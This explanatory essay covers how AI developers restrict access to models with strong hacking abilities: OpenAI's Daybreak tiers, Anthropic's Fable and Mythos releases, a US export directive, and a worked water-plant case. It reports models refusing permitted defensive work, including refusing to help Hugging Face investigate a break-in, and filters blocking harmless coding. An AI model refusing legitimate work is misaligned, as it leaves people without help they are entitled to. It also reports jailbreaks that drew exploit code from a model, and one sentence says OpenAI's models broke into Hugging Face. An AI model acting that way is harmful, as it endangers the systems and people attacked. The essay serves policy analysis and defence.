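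An identity check should discourage amateurs, who would risk arrest if they misused the model. It is less effective against a state, which can supply people with real documents and jobs. North Korea has already placed workers in foreign technology companies under false pretenses, and some of those companies might qualify for access.

On April 14, OpenAI added tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the most thoroughly checked users. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that the company added to its Daybreak program in August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red offers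 models trained for security research, including writing attacks to prove that a flaw is real.

OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, the same model with Blue access 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access 95 percent. Protection against the most dangerous requests therefore depends almost entirely on who gets Red access. Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike were among the companies that joined Daybreak in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

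### Anthropic picks partners

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

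Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. That day, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them working in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organizations whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

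A short list of organizations can still include many people. In April, a group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group guessed the model's location from leaked details of Anthropic's past practices and had been using the model since its release. The group reportedly hadn't attacked anyone. But a state's agents could have gained access the same way, and they would have had more reason to keep it secret.

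### The export directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters on hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted, went to a small group of defenders. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

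Three days later, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26 the department let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

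The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. By that account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the directive ignored what they could already do with other models.

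Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She also said the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government didn't explain its concern in detail, so outsiders can't rule out that it knew something more serious.

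The legal basis was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends companies private letters like this one, but that its breadth was unprecedented.

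The episode also matters for concentrated power. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June directive as more punishment. Nobody has shown that it was, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later described the two weeks of talks as making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A government that can switch off a company's best product on such loose grounds has leverage over any AI company that refuses its requests.

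Defenders and ordinary customers lost out, while attackers could carry on with other models. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

### Astra with its hacking abilities held back

OpenAI combined several of the options when it released GPT-6 Astra. Organizations in Daybreak got the model first, on September 3, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

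OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. It said these testers were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government, but it declined to name the organizations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model could help defenders without helping attackers too much. In April, OpenAI had not been offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies. Governments defend networks and also break into them, so outsiders can't tell whether this access is purely defensive without knowing which agencies have the model.

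In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate filters, so fewer than the remaining 8.5 percent should succeed in practice. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company also admitted the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work.

### Wide access or a narrow head start

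OpenAI argues that every defender needs these tools before attackers have them. In April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Anthropic argued in June that no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to generally release a model with Mythos-level hacking ability. It expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the most important software to be safer by then.

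Which argument is better depends on who can fix the problem. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every customer can install the repair, so one partner can protect millions of people who never use the model. But if a hospital has set up its own network badly, nobody at Microsoft or Apple will find the mistake, so giving those companies access first doesn't help the hospital. Anthropic's approach therefore suits flaws in shared software, while OpenAI's suits weaknesses that each organization has to find for itself.

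In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together. OpenAI first gave Astra to a small group. Anthropic now lets security teams apply for advanced abilities on several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. Both limit access at first when a model is much better at hacking than the last one. Their remaining disagreement is about how fast to widen access, and neither has published a date or a measurable condition for doing so.

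### Does restriction make things worse?

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the American foreign policy think tank the Stimson Center, opposes restricting access at all. It argues that restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from *resilience*, the ability of computer systems to withstand attacks. It predicts that an open model will have Mythos's abilities within a year even with restrictions. It also points out that the June directive showed other countries how suddenly they could lose American AI, which may push them toward Chinese models.

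The claim about concentration is well founded, since one developer chose Glasswing's launch partners, which include some of the largest companies in the world. The claim about resilience is weaker. Stimson cites a proposed $700 million cut to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, but offers no evidence that spending on restrictions caused it. Glasswing also pays for defensive work, so restricting a model doesn't have to come at the expense of strengthening software.

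The main reply is that a temporary lead lets defenders fix flaws first. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. But the reply holds only if the fixes arrive, and by November only about 4 percent of the flaws in VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's findings had a recorded fix. A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. On October 29, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders will therefore lose some of their lead if they publish fixes faster than people can install them.

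Restrictions can also shut out a defender during an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, American models refused to help the company investigate, so it used the open GLM-5.2 instead. This is one incident, but it is the best practical evidence for Stimson's side because the filters hindered only the victim.

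Even Z.ai, a company committed to open models, has seen some value in delay, announcing on August 14 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first. Three days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells a competing product, but the worry is reasonable. Two weeks may be enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but a water company or a hospital needs much longer.

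A restriction is therefore easiest to defend when it has an end date and the people with access are producing fixes that reach everyone else. Stimson's objection is much stronger against a restriction that meets neither condition.

### Biology

Controlling access to a few large models is less effective in biology, because many specialized tools are already open. Microsoft's researchers needed only freely available design tools to get altered toxins past DNA screening. A company can't control those tools by limiting its own chatbot, but it can stop the chatbot from teaching beginners how to use them.

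A common proposal for new and more capable tools is a *trusted tester* scheme, which gives approved researchers abilities that the public version lacks. In June, Anthropic planned one for biologists who wanted to use Fable 5, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company now accepts applications from life science organizations for Mythos 5.2.

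Such a scheme should work well against newcomers. In Righetti's first scenario, about 1.2 STEM graduates a year would try to make a virus as a weapon. If a scheme admitted 5,000 biologists with doctorates, and they were only as malicious as Righetti assumes, one of them would try about every 670 years. But any attacker it did admit would be unusually dangerous. Endo had trained in virology, and Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had worked in a government laboratory for years. Both could have passed a check of identity and scientific background. A state program could also apply through an ordinary university.

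A head start helps defenders less in biology than in software, because a new vaccine can take years. AISI measured the lag between closed and open-weight models only for hacking, so it may be different for biology. Developers of biological design tools therefore have more reason to keep weights closed, or to leave data on dangerous viruses out of training. Governments have more reason to protect the physical steps, above all by screening orders for synthetic DNA, since this works whichever model an attacker used.

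### A procedure for deciding

A developer or regulator can work through six questions.

1. What can the model do that freely available tools can't? If the answer is nothing dangerous, restricting it will cost defenders something and attackers nothing.
2. Who would do the added harm? Filters and identity checks work best against newcomers. Against states, protecting the weights and limiting the number of people with access matter more.
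3. Who has to act to reduce the harm, and do they need the model to do it? Some defenders need only a patch or a warning.
4. How long will it take them, and will an open model catch up first?
5. Who gains power over others by having access, and who chooses them?
6. What will end the restriction?

If an open model will catch up before the defenders are ready, they need money and staff more than they need a longer restriction.

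#### When to widen access, and when to narrow it

The developer should widen access when the most exposed organizations have installed the main fixes, or when outside testers have tried hard and failed to find a broad way around the filters. Even if neither condition is met, it should widen access once an open model matches the restricted one, because the restriction then hinders only people who obey it. An organization under attack needs a faster route, with someone on call who can approve its request within hours.

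Some new jailbreaks may be a reason to narrow access again. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little skill it needs, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score close to zero on the first criterion. Regulators could use the same scale, as long as someone other than the developer does the scoring.

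#### Checks on those who get in

Approving an organization is weak evidence of what its staff will do a year later. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small devices that make an account much harder to steal, and it monitors how they use the models. The leak through Anthropic's contractor shows that these checks have to cover suppliers too. Access should expire unless the user reapplies, and it should cover only the systems the user is responsible for.

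Monitoring customers carries a privacy risk. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Such records help to catch criminals, but a government could demand them for other reasons, so a short limit on storage is a useful safeguard.

Powerful users need a further check, because the developer may be unable or unwilling to challenge them. If a government agency has access, a court or an inspector the agency's head can't dismiss should be able to read its logs. The developer should also publish the names of the organizations it has admitted, unless naming one would help an attacker. OpenAI has refused to name Astra's testers, so the public can't judge whom the company has strengthened.

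#### A worked case

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in the controllers that run pumps at water plants and write working attacks on them. In this hypothetical case, free models can't do this, and an open model will probably catch up in six months (an illustrative figure). A few states can already attack such controllers, but ordinary criminals can't, so the main added danger comes from newcomers.

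Twelve companies make the controllers, and 600 of their engineers would use the model. They need two months to write fixes. The water companies, which have 5,400 security staff between them, then need four months to install the fixes. The work will take the whole six months, so it has to start at once.

Suppose that in any month, one user in 10,000 misuses the model or loses control of an account. If all 6,000 people get access immediately, the developer should expect 1.2 such incidents in the first two months, before any fix exists. If only the manufacturers' engineers get access, it should expect 0.12. Waiting two months does the water companies little harm, since they can't rewrite the controllers' software themselves.

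| Period | Manufacturers | Water companies | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | Full version | No access, but a warning to list their controllers and disconnect any they can | Version that refuses work on controllers |
| Next four months | Full version | Version that detects the flaws but won't write attacks | Version that refuses work on controllers |
| After an open model catches up | Full version | Full version, after verification | Version that detects the flaws but won't write attacks |

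At the start, the government's cybersecurity agency gets the full version because it has to coordinate the repairs, but the spy agency does not. An independent inspector reads the logs to make sure the two agencies don't share an account. This check depends on the government's consent, so a determined government could overrule it.

If an open model appears after three months instead of six, the developer should move straight to the last row, even though most plants will still be unprotected. Criminals will have the ability by then, and the water companies will need the best tools they can get. If the open model arrives on time but half the plants haven't installed the fixes, the government would do better to pay for engineers to visit those plants, because extending the restriction won't help them.
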